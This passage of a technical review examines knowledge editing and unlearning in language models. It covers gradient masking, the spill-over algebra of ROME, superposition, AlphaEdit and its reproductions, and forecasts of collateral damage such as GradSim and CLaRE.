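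- All remaining text trains the whole model as normal.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and dedicated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer to biology. After training, they set these weights to zero. They measured the damage by estimating how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same performance. The table compares their method with leaving articles out of the training data.

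| Subject | Selective gradient masking | No biology articles | No biology or related articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | -10% | -15% |

The figures are negative because the models trained without biology articles used the saved computing to train on other text. The deletion left general knowledge almost intact without a repair step, unlike in the virology experiment.

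The 38 per cent for related subjects is harder to judge. Articles on medicine contain much biology, so the deletion was meant to cause some of this loss. Some may also come from what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the dedicated weights handle a subject, related unlabelled text tends to train them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model that learned English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the rest of the model learned only as much from it as an ordinary model would from about one million tokens. Absorption makes the deletion more thorough, but it could also extend the deletion to knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

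Confinement also made the subject harder to learn. Before the deletion, the Wikipedia model performed so poorly on biology that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85 per cent less computing. A looser version of the masking, with more dedicated units, reduced this figure to 30 per cent, and deletion still removed most of the biology knowledge (88 per cent by the same measure). Like the failed attempts to store personal records in 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, this suggests that knowledge doesn't fit easily into a few isolated weights.

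Restoring the biology knowledge that Shilov and colleagues deleted also took seven times as much biology text as restoring it after unlearning with RMU. But their models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well the models predict text, not how well they answer questions. The method also has to be part of the original training, so it can't locate or remove knowledge in an existing model.

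### Separation without a known location

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used selective gradient masking to vary how separate biology is from other subjects inside a model. They wanted to see how this separation affects ordinary unlearning, so they left the dedicated weights in place. They trained six models on Wikipedia, using masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training. They measured separation by comparing the models' final-layer vectors for biology articles with those for general articles. More masking led to more separation, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 per cent.

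They then unlearned biology from each model with WGA, RMU and a third method, WDR, which pushes the weights away from their old values while training on the text to keep. None of the methods used information about the dedicated weights. They compared the models at the same level of forgetting, when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With WGA and RMU, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much general knowledge as the model without masking. With WDR, the reduction was only 1.3-fold, and the error ranges overlapped.

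Separation was therefore associated with fewer side effects even when the edit was not confined to the dedicated weights. This fits the explanation for why the two oracle experiments differ.

Some results with RMU were irregular. The model with 20 per cent masking did about as well as the most separated ones, and the order of the models on medicine, chemistry and environment was unclear. With WGA and WDR, that order was the same as for general knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed properties of the models other than separation.

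This experiment comes closest to testing the narrowness question, because none of the others with chosen locations varied how concentrated the knowledge was. More masking pushes knowledge of biology into a small share of the weights, so concentration probably rose along with separation. But Wybitul and colleagues measured only separation, and they compared six models rather than different facts in one model. To tell the two properties apart, researchers would need some models that store a subject in a few weights that other subjects also use heavily, and others that spread it over many weights that nothing else depends on.

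## Why a one-layer edit reaches other facts

The experiments so far edit a model in different places and then measure the side effects. For ROME, one can also calculate how an edit to one matrix changes the layer's output for every other fact. The calculation shows which properties of a fact affect this change.

### The spill-over of a rank-one edit

ROME replaces the matrix $W$ with $W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$, so that the edited subject's key $k_*$ produces the new value $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that already exist. For any other key $k'$, the layer's output changes by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k'$. Inserting the formula for $\Lambda$ gives

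$$W'k' - Wk' = (v_* - Wk_*)\; r(k'), \qquad r(k') = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k'}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The first factor is the change that the edit makes to the edited subject's own value. The ratio $r(k')$ is the share of that change that carries over to the other key's value. It is 1 for $k_*$ and 0 for a key whose value the update doesn't change.

In this expression, the damage at this layer depends on the overlap between keys and the size of the change in value. The expression doesn't include the tracing effect or concentration. Tracing could still predict damage indirectly, for instance if facts with a strong tracing effect needed larger changes, but the regression on GPT-J showed almost no such relation.

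In this example, keys again have two entries, but now $k_* = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The table gives the ratio for two other keys, both with $C$ equal to the identity matrix and with the earlier $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, where existing keys tend to have a first entry of larger magnitude than the second.

| Other key | Ratio with $C$ = identity | Ratio with $C$ = diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the common direction | 0.71 | 0.28 |
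| (0, 1), the rare direction | 0.71 | 1.13 |

ROME reduces the change along the common direction but increases it along the rare one, where the output now changes by more than it does for the edited key. This lowers the average squared change across keys. Suppose the layer holds four keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), which gives $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The squared ratios then add up to 1.6, compared with 2.5 if ROME had ignored $C$. In general the sum is $1/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$, and no other edit to this matrix that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ gives a smaller one. The sum is smaller when the edited subject has an unusual key. But even when the sum is small, the output for a fact with a rare key can change a lot.

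The formula also explains why ROME does so much damage to the edited subject's other properties. A language model processes text from left to right, so its computation at the last word of "The Eiffel Tower" can't depend on whether the rest of the prompt is about the city or the opening year. The key is the same in both cases, so the edit changes the layer's output by the same amount, whatever the choice of $C$. Only later layers can separate the two questions, by picking out the city from the altered vector in one case and the year in the other.

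Later layers may also amplify the rest of the spill-over, cancel part of it or not respond to it. The ratio therefore measures the disturbance at the edited layer, not the number of wrong answers.

### Which subjects and facts suffer

Checking these predictions in an ordinary model is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the facts it has learned. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, therefore trained small models on invented facts. They built two networks of facts, each with 200 entities and 50 relations. In the uniform network, any two entities were equally likely to be connected. The other, like real-world knowledge, had hubs, which are a few entities with very many connections. Each training text was three made-up words for a subject, a relation and an object. The models had the GPT-2 architecture with 6,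 12 or 24 layers, and all learned at least 99 per cent of the facts.

The researchers then used ROME to change the object of one fact at a time. They edited the first MLP layer, where causal tracing had found the strongest effect. The table shows how many other facts the model still recalled correctly and how much the update changed the layer's output for those facts.

| Network and layers | Same subject, still correct | Same relation, still correct | Same subject, size of change | Same relation, size of change |
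|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 6 | 57.2% | 99.96% | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Uniform, 12 | 39.6% | 99.8% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Uniform, 24 | 35.9% | 99.1% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Hubs, 6 | 47.6% | 99.9% | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Hubs, 12 | 24.8% | 99.9% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Hubs, 24 | 16.5% | 99.8% | 5.9 | 4.7 |

Nearly all the damage was to facts about the edited subject, as expected from the algebra. The last two columns also show how much later layers matter. In the 24-layer model with hubs, facts that shared only the relation received 80 per cent as much change as facts that shared the subject, yet the model kept almost all of the first group.

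Takahashi and colleagues asked which subjects cause wide damage when edited. In the network with hubs, the loss of accuracy after an edit rose with the number of connections the subject had (rank correlations of 0.82, 0.89 and 0.94 for the three model sizes). In the uniform network, where the number of connections varies less, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.33. The relationship arises partly because a subject with more connections has more facts that can be damaged when an edit harms the subject's own facts.

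Damage also increased with edit intensity, the distance that the edit moves the subject's vector at the edited layer. This distance corresponds closely to the length of $v_* - Wk_*$, the first factor in the spill-over formula. The correlation was about 0.3 in the uniform network and 0.64 and 0.71 in the two smaller models with hubs, but close to zero (-0.05) in the largest one.

They also compared the facts about an edited subject that went wrong with those that stayed correct. In all six models, the relations in the facts that went wrong were more similar to the edited relation, by 0.03 to 0.11, where average similarity ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. The objects of these facts also tended to lie in denser regions, where many possible answers have similar vectors and a small change can swap one for another. This second pattern was reversed in the 6-layer model of the uniform network, and the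 difference was below 0.01 in four of the other five models, although Takahashi and colleagues call the pattern consistent.

A third marker, called knowledge distortion, is the change in the model's final vector divided by the change in the subject's vector. It was higher for the damaged facts in every model. Because calculating it requires the edited model, it partly measures the damage and can't be used to predict it.

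These models are far simpler than a real language model, with one token per name and no sentences. But they show that the facts most at risk are those that later layers can't easily separate from the edited one. The edited fact's tracing effect doesn't measure how separable the facts are.

### Facts stored in overlapping directions

Spill-over to other subjects would disappear if their keys had a ratio of exactly zero. This isn't possible for all the facts in a layer. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so at most 6,400 of them can be mutually perpendicular, and the model stores far more facts than that. Networks can represent more items by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which researchers call superposition.

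Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same ratio and rewrote it to show what kind of overlap counts:

$$r(k') = \frac{(C^{-1/2}k_*)^\top (C^{-1/2}k')}{\lVert C^{-1/2}k_* \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying by $C^{-1/2}$, called whitening, rescales the space so that existing keys are spread equally across all directions. Two keys can therefore look similar in the raw activations and still barely interfere, if the direction they share is common to most keys. In Llama 3 8B, the angles between raw keys showed no clear tendency, while the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees.

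The researchers computed the ratio for all pairs among 128 CounterFact subjects, in every layer of 11 models. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some much larger ones. Larger models had less overlap than smaller ones in the same family, and early layers had less than late ones.

Among the most extreme pairs in GPT-J's first layer were the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Both pairs had a ratio of 1.00, so an edit there that made French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. A possible explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same token. GPT-J's first MLP block receives each token before any attention block has added information about the preceding words, so names with the same last token have the same key. This is simpler than Hu and colleagues' suggestion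 that such pairs are closely related in meaning. If it is right, some of the worst spill-over in early layers has little to do with meaning.

With repeated edits, the change to an old fact is the sum of the contributions from all of them:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(k')\,\delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change in value that edit $i$ makes, and $r_i(k')$ is its ratio for the old key. Hu and colleagues argue that this sum eventually grows large enough to ruin the model, and they call superposition the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. The formula supports the weaker claim that overlap makes interference unavoidable. The ratios are spread around zero, so the edits' contributions can partly cancel. How fast the sum grows also depends on how large each change is and whether the changes point in similar directions.

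### Distorted structure

A model may also lose information contained in how it arranges many facts. For example, language models often represent the months of the year as a ring, with consecutive months next to each other. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied what an edit does to such a ring.

In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 entities arranged in three circular orders. The relations linked each entity to its neighbours up to four steps away in either direction. The model recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts, depending on the circular order, and could also infer facts it had never seen. Its internal vectors formed rings that matched the circular orders.

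The researchers then used ROME to replace a correct neighbour with a wrong one that was one to four steps away from it. To measure the damage to the rings, they compared the table of distances between all entities before the edit ($D_\varnothing$) and after it ($D_*$):

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert}$$

The table shows the average results for relations in a circular order that the editor was supposed to leave alone.

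| Distance between old and new answer | Change in recall, percentage points | Distortion $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | -66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | -75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | -75.4 | 27.3 |

Even edits that corrected a mistake in the model lowered recall by about 22 points. Across edited models, the distortion explained 90.5 per cent of the variance in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues take this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the distortion causes the loss. A larger change in value might instead cause both the distortion and the lost accuracy. Neighbours on the ring have similar vectors, so moving an answer by one step needs only a small change, and moving it further needs a larger one. Values of $R$ above 20 also mean, by definition, that the distances between entities had grown many times over, so these edits did much more than rearrange the ring.

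In a test on a real model, Llama 3 8B, researchers used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the order of the months. One prompt was about which month comes eight months after January, and the edits moved the answer one, two or three months too early. The further they moved it, the more they distorted the model's ring-shaped representation of the months and the worse the model did on a general reasoning exam. These edits deliberately contradicted the facts around them, so they are a harsher test than ordinary corrections. They suggest that side effects depend on the new answer as well as the old fact. Tracing can't measure the new answer's effect because it examines only how the model recalls the old answer.

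### Old facts that survive the edit

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that setting some of the edited weights to zero is often enough to recover the old fact without the original weights, and that zeroing the same positions works for many different edits. This suggests that the edits often don't erase the old fact.

They made thousands of CounterFact edits and trained one mask on them, which marks each weight in the edited matrix to keep or delete. Training rewarded the mask for making the model prefer the old answer again, deleting few weights, and keeping other predictions close to those of the unedited model. They then applied the mask to edits not used in training.

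| Editor and model | Weights deleted from the layer | New edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 7 per cent of the time. Applying the mask before editing also reduced the success rate of edits from 98 to 38 per cent. The new edits came from the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask may work less well on other kinds of facts.

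Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them. The edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, later attention heads attend to it too much, and the old fact no longer reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL, the unedited model gave the true answer an average probability of 0.045, while the ROME-edited model gave the false answer 0.87. This fits the idea from the GPT-J study that an edit can outweigh the contributions of many other layers, regardless of where the fact is stored. It may also help explain the "loud facts" that appear in unrelated text when a prompt mentions the edited subject.

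Some of the general damage also seems to be in the same weights. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask reduced it to 25.7. But in Llama 3.2, ROME had barely affected perplexity, and the mask raised it slightly.

Different edits share a set of weights, possibly because of the form of the ROME update. Every update to a matrix uses the same $C^{-1}$, which shifts the change towards directions that are rare among existing keys. Edits to unrelated facts may therefore be concentrated in the same few directions, even though their keys differ.

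### Projecting the edit away from other keys

The spill-over formula suggests a remedy, which is to keep the edit out of the directions that other facts use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys to be preserved as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They then build a projection $P$ that deletes the directions these keys occupy. If $PK_0 = 0$, any update $\Delta$ can pass through the projection without changing the preserved outputs:

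$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

AlphaEdit looks for the projected update that best produces the new value, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large changes. For a single edit, the output for another key then changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(Pk_*)^\top k'}{\lVert Pk_* \rVert^2 + \lambda}$$

In the two-entry example, suppose (1, 0) is the only preserved key, so that $P$ deletes the first entry. Without a penalty, the ratio for (1, 0) falls to 0, but the ratio for (0, 1) rises to 1.41. The projection is an extreme form of ROME's trade-off, since it protects the listed directions completely and disturbs the rest more. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the edited key receives only half of the intended change. If $k_*$ lay entirely in the preserved direction, the edit would have no effect. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this limit in real models, where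 edits become weaker when the subject's key overlaps heavily with the existing keys.

AlphaEdit improves the results of long series of edits. The first four rows of the table come from Fang and colleagues, who made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. The last two come from *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), which confirmed the main scores and then continued to 10,000 edits.

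| | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME, 2,000 edits | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 edits | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 edits | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 edits | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

After only 2,000 edits, the neighbourhood score had dropped by more than 21 points, so the guarantee doesn't hold for similar subjects in practice. At 5,000 edits, all three scores were at chance level. The partial recovery by 10,000 edits is hard to explain. It was stronger in GPT-J, where success returned to 97.8, and Suresh and Hariharan do not settle whether the evaluation is at fault.

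One reason for the gap is that real keys leave no direction completely free. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has full rank, in which case the only projection satisfying $PK_0 = 0$ is one that deletes everything. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions in which the keys have only small components as if they were free. Each edit then slightly changes the outputs it should preserve, and over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B this leakage grew, often beyond that of MEMIT. Liu and colleagues propose restoring an explicit penalty on the leakage and also protecting the keys of earlier edits.

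The projection may not be the main source of AlphaEdit's protection. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the default settings, the projection removes only a few dozen directions from Llama 3 8B's keys. Switching it off hardly changed the results, whereas weakening the penalty on large updates made performance collapse. When the projection was forced to remove more directions, neighbouring facts were better preserved, but the edits and their paraphrases succeeded much less often. The removed directions evidently carried information that the edits needed.

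Their own method drops the projection and penalises changes more heavily for weights to which the model's predictions are sensitive. They estimate this sensitivity from 1,000 exam questions unrelated to the edits. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the neighbourhood score was 75.7, compared with 72.2 when the penalty was the same for every weight and 73.3 for AlphaEdit. This modest gain comes from measuring what else a weight does, which a localisation measure for the edited fact leaves out.

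The algebra also assumes that the output of each MLP block is added to the running vector unchanged, which isn't true of some models. Gemma 2 rescales the output first. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this is why AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2 2B, with a success score of 45.3 after 2,000 edits, although it reached 99.8 on Qwen2.5 3B. The spill-over formula still describes what the matrix writes, but the rescaling changes how much of it reaches the later layers.

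No projection of this kind can protect the edited subject's other properties, because they share the key that the edit has to change. This may be why, in tests by Huang and colleagues, AlphaEdit did slightly more damage than ROME to facts that should have stayed the same.

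## Similarity between facts as a forecast of damage

How much a ROME edit to one fact affects another depends on how much the two facts' keys overlap, which a score for a single fact can't capture. Some researchers instead predict damage from how similar two facts look inside the unedited model.

### Similar gradients

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure called GradSim. For a fact $x$ with prompt $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, the gradient of the answer's probability shows how fast that probability would rise with a change in each weight. GradSim is the cosine between the gradients of two facts:

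$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

The idea makes most sense for ordinary training. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of fact $x$ changes the probability of fact $y$'s answer by about

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\rVert\;\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)$$

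A gradient step that makes one fact more or less probable therefore shifts facts with similar gradients in the same direction, and barely affects facts whose gradients are perpendicular. ROME and MEMIT don't follow this gradient, so the formula doesn't guarantee that GradSim predicts their side effects.

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim with both editors on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, using RippleEdits. For facts that should change along with the edited one, the correlation between GradSim and the effect of the edit reached 0.85. For facts that should stay the same, where any change is a side effect, they found no significant correlation. The outcome measure may be partly responsible. It counted rises and falls in an answer's probability as opposite results, so a predictor of how far the probability moves in either direction could look useless.

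Similar gradients also don't mean that two facts are logically connected. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements had very similar gradients. When prompted for the language he speaks, the models often output "Syria", and GradSim was much higher for that wrong answer than for "Arabic".

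Huang and colleagues later found a similar split between wanted and unwanted changes in GPT-J. They sorted edits into thirds by gradient similarity and, separately, by the cosine between keys at the edited layer, and compared the results of five editors. Edits with higher gradient similarity made more of the required changes for most editors, but gradient similarity was less strongly linked to damage. Damage rose with key similarity, most clearly when the keys of the facts to be preserved were close to one another, so the arrangement of those facts may matter as well as their distance from the edited one.

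### Similar hidden states

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, compare hidden states instead of gradients. Their measure, CLaRE, takes each fact's hidden state $h$ at the last token of the subject, at the deepest layer that causal tracing marks as critical, and computes

$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

Suppose hidden states have only three entries, and the model has $(2, 1, 2)$ for the Space Needle and $(1, 2, 2)$ for Pike Place Market. Their dot product is $2 + 2 + 4 = 8$ and both vectors have length 3, so their CLaRE score is $8/9$, or 0.89. If Marie Curie has $(2, -2, 1)$, her score with the Space Needle is $4/9$, or 0.44. A higher CLaRE score predicts more damage, so an edit to the Space Needle should disturb the model's facts about Pike Place Market more than those about Curie.

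The score doesn't depend on the new answer, so it is the same whether the edit moves the Space Needle to Boston or to Sydney. It also can't rank facts about one subject if their prompts begin with the subject's name, because such facts share the same hidden state at the name and always score 1. That score correctly marks them as high-risk but doesn't show which of the subject's properties will survive an edit.

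CLaRE needs much less compute and storage than GradSim because it uses no gradients and stores one short vector per fact. For Llama 3 8B, that vector takes up about 16 kilobytes, while a full gradient takes up about 32 gigabytes. Storing the 11,427 facts in Baser and colleagues' collection would take about 190 megabytes with CLaRE and over 360 terabytes with GradSim.

### A thousand pairs per model

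Baser and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models. In every pair, they edited one fact and used the other as a control. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT; the last two are methods that restrain the weight change. They measured two effects on the control fact:

- The logit shift is the length of the difference between the model's logit vectors before and after the edit.
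- The log-probability shift is the absolute change in the logarithm of the original answer's probability.

The table shows the rank correlations between each predictor and each effect. Each range covers the five editors.

| Model | Logit shift, GradSim | Logit shift, CLaRE | Log-probability, GradSim | Log-probability, CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
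| GPT-J | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.31 to 0.47 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

CLaRE had the higher correlation in all 30 comparisons. These correlations are also far stronger than any Hase and colleagues found between tracing effects and damage, but the two studies addressed different questions. Hase and colleagues asked which edits do more damage to similar subjects, whereas Baser and colleagues asked which control facts an edit disturbs. Their controls ranged from facts closely related to the edited one to facts from other fields.

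The way they chose the pairs probably raised the correlations. They first made edits with AlphaEdit, and then picked pairs that covered a wide range of logit shifts. Most pairs in the collection have a CLaRE score between 0.2 and 0.6, where the researchers saw almost no change after an edit, so a random sample would have contained far fewer badly damaged facts. Widening the range of an outcome strengthens its correlation with a predictor. If the correlation among random pairs is $r$, and the sample's standard deviation is $u$ times as large as theirs, the usual formula for the correlation in the sample is

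$$\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

With $r = 0.4$ and $u = 3$, this gives 0.79. The formula applies to ordinary correlations and assumes a linear relationship, so it only illustrates how large the effect could be. The paper does not report a correlation for randomly drawn pairs.

GradSim's results may reflect the same problem. In the 2024 study, it had no significant correlation with changes to facts that should stay the same, but here the correlation is 0.69. The sampling may explain part of the difference, though Baser and colleagues also used different facts and counted changes in either direction. The comparison between CLaRE and GradSim is more reliable than the size of either correlation because both predictors were tested on the same pairs.

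Similar wording may also explain part of the correlation. Many prompts in the collection, such as "The official language of Poland is", share a template with others, and two prompts built from one template could have similar hidden states and also respond similarly to an edit. Comparing CLaRE with a simple measure of word overlap would show how much the hidden states add to the forecast. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't establish that similar hidden states cause the damage.

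### Large shifts and changed answers

A large logit shift can leave the model's answer unchanged. Adding 1 to every logit in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens produces a shift of about 224, but all the probabilities stay the same. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, uses the prompt "She poured the milk into the" to show that a small shift can change the answer. Suppose the model prefers "cup" to "glass" by 0.52 to 0.48. Lowering the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and raising that of "glass" by 0.5 is a shift of only 0.71, but the probability of "cup" falls to 0.28 and the answer becomes "glass".

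Xu also found such mismatches in ten real models. On average, the predicted probabilities changed several times as much when the final hidden state moved along the directions that affect the logits least as when it moved the same distance in a random direction. Logit shift, the effect CLaRE predicted best, is therefore an unreliable measure of damage.

The log-probability shift is closer to what someone editing a model cares about, because it measures the change in the correct answer's probability. CLaRE's correlations with it are lower, but still between 0.70 and 0.85. However, the shift counts as damage even when the correct answer becomes more probable, and neither measure counts how many answers went from right to wrong.

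Baser and colleagues stress that a high score signals risk and not certain damage. They list six pairs with high scores but, in their view, minimal changes:

| Model | Edit | Control fact | CLaRE | Log-probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of Denmark to London | Capital of Sweden | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| GPT-J | Capital of France to London | Capital of Russia | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| GPT-J | Norman Mailer's prize to an Academy Award | Ernest Hemingway's citizenship | 0.79 | 1.16 |
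| Llama 3 8B | A football club's sport to basketball | Another club's headquarters | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | Germany's language to English | Poland's language | 0.84 | 1.43 |
| GPT-2 XL | Italy's language to French | The Dutch Republic's language | 0.93 | 2.12 |

Only the Danish example shows a clearly minimal shift. A shift of 1.43 means the answer's probability changed by a factor of about four, so if it fell, an answer that started at 0.60 would end at 0.14. Most of these pairs are weak examples of facts that stayed undamaged despite a high score.

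### Choosing the layer to read

CLaRE uses localisation to choose the layer at which it compares facts, and this layer is the same for every fact in a model. It doesn't use a fact's own tracing effect or how concentrated that effect is. To test the choice of layer, Baser and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer. The table shows the rank correlations with logit shift, again as ranges over the five editors. The last column is for a layer about a third of the way up the model, chosen by a rule of thumb that needs no tracing.

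| Model | Deepest traced layer | Best layer for each editor | One-third depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.766 to 0.880 (layer 18) | 0.775 to 0.880 | 0.763 to 0.880 (layer 16) |
| GPT-J | 0.801 to 0.927 (layer 9) | 0.801 to 0.930 | the same layer |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.617 to 0.705 (layer 9) | 0.617 to 0.705 | 0.610 to 0.695 (layer 11) |

The deepest traced layer was always within 0.01 of the best one, but layers two steps away did about as well. In GPT-2 XL, layer 16 was slightly better than layer 18 for three of the five editors, and in Llama 3, layer 11 was worse by at most about 0.01. Tracing can help identify a good range of layers for measuring similarity, but here choosing a layer at a fixed fraction of the model's depth would have worked nearly as well.

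The correlation may also peak in this region because the edits are made there. Baser and colleagues took both their editing settings and their traced layers from EasyEdit, a software library for model editing, so the layer where they measured similarity is probably the last one that most of these editors change. The spill-over formula predicts that overlap at the edited layer matters, wherever the model stores the fact. Editing a much later layer would help distinguish the two explanations. If the best layer for measuring similarity moved with the edit, that would suggest the layer is informative because it is edited, rather than because tracing identified it.

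The same table casts doubt on the main results for Llama 3. The layer-by-layer analysis used the same pairs, editors and outcome as the main comparison, so the correlations at the deepest traced layer should match the main results. For Llama 3 they are between 0.10 and 0.24 lower, and even the best layer's correlations are below the main results. With AlphaEdit, for example, the correlation is 0.876 in the main results and 0.652 in the layer-by-layer table. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower correlations would still be higher than GradSim's, but they would make CLaRE a much weaker forecast for Llama 3, the newest of the three models.

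### Graphs of similar facts

Because CLaRE takes little compute, Baser and colleagues could compare all of the roughly 65 million pairs of facts in their collection. From the scores they built entanglement graphs, in which each fact is a node and a line joins any two facts that score above 0.7. They chose this threshold because an edit had little effect on facts that scored below it, and the effects rose steeply above it.

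They then used an algorithm to find groups of closely connected facts. One group in GPT-J contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88 per cent of its connections are between facts about different subjects. A test limited to the edited subject would miss most of the group's connections.

The fact with the most lines in GPT-J is Kate Winslet's citizenship, with 1,257. The highest count is 296 in GPT-2 XL and 89 in Llama 3. The paper's lists describe the counted facts as ones that an edit "affects", but the counts are of similar facts, not of measured damage. The counts also don't show that GPT-J is 14 times as fragile as Llama 3, since hidden states may be more alike overall in one model than in another. The graphs are more useful for ranking facts within a model, for example to choose which ones to check after an edit.

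### Protecting the predicted neighbours

A forecast could also make the edit safer by showing which facts to protect. Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit protects the same general sample of knowledge in every edit. *Moir* reports that replacing the sample's usual Wikipedia text with text closer to the model's training data preserved specialised abilities in OLMo 2 much better, but made the edits somewhat less effective.

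Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that edits mostly disturb facts with similar embeddings. Their method, an early one based on similarity, repairs the damage after an edit by retraining the model on the facts that changed most. After 200 edits to scattered facts, it limited the average rise in perplexity on the most similar facts to 1.42, compared with 1.54 for MEMIT, a small gain.

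Several newer editors protect selected neighbours during the edit:

- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, create artificial neighbours by adding random noise to the embeddings of the edited prompt, much as causal tracing does to the subject. The editor then penalises changes in the model's predictions for these neighbours. Over 1,000 edits to three models, adding this penalty to AlphaEdit raised the neighbourhood score by 1.9 to 2.8 points and lowered the paraphrase score by 1 to 1.5 points.
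- Huang and colleagues select neighbours by their relation to the edited fact. Their editor penalises large changes in value, and the penalty is up to twice as strong if the edited key resembles a protected one. Without the penalty, relation specificity in Llama 3 fell from 72.4 to 56.1.
- Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, protect other facts about the edited subject. They train a module to split the subject's hidden state into a part related to the edited fact and a part that carries the rest. The editor changes the first part and tries to hold the second constant.
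- *ALOE* (2026) trains each edit to respond to paraphrases but not to prompts about the same subject's other properties. Its score for preserving other outputs stayed between 0.981 and 1.000 in series of 839 to 1,301 edits.

The last two methods protect the edited subject's other properties, which AlphaEdit's projection can't protect. Zhang and colleagues do this by restricting how the value may change, instead of trying to separate the keys.

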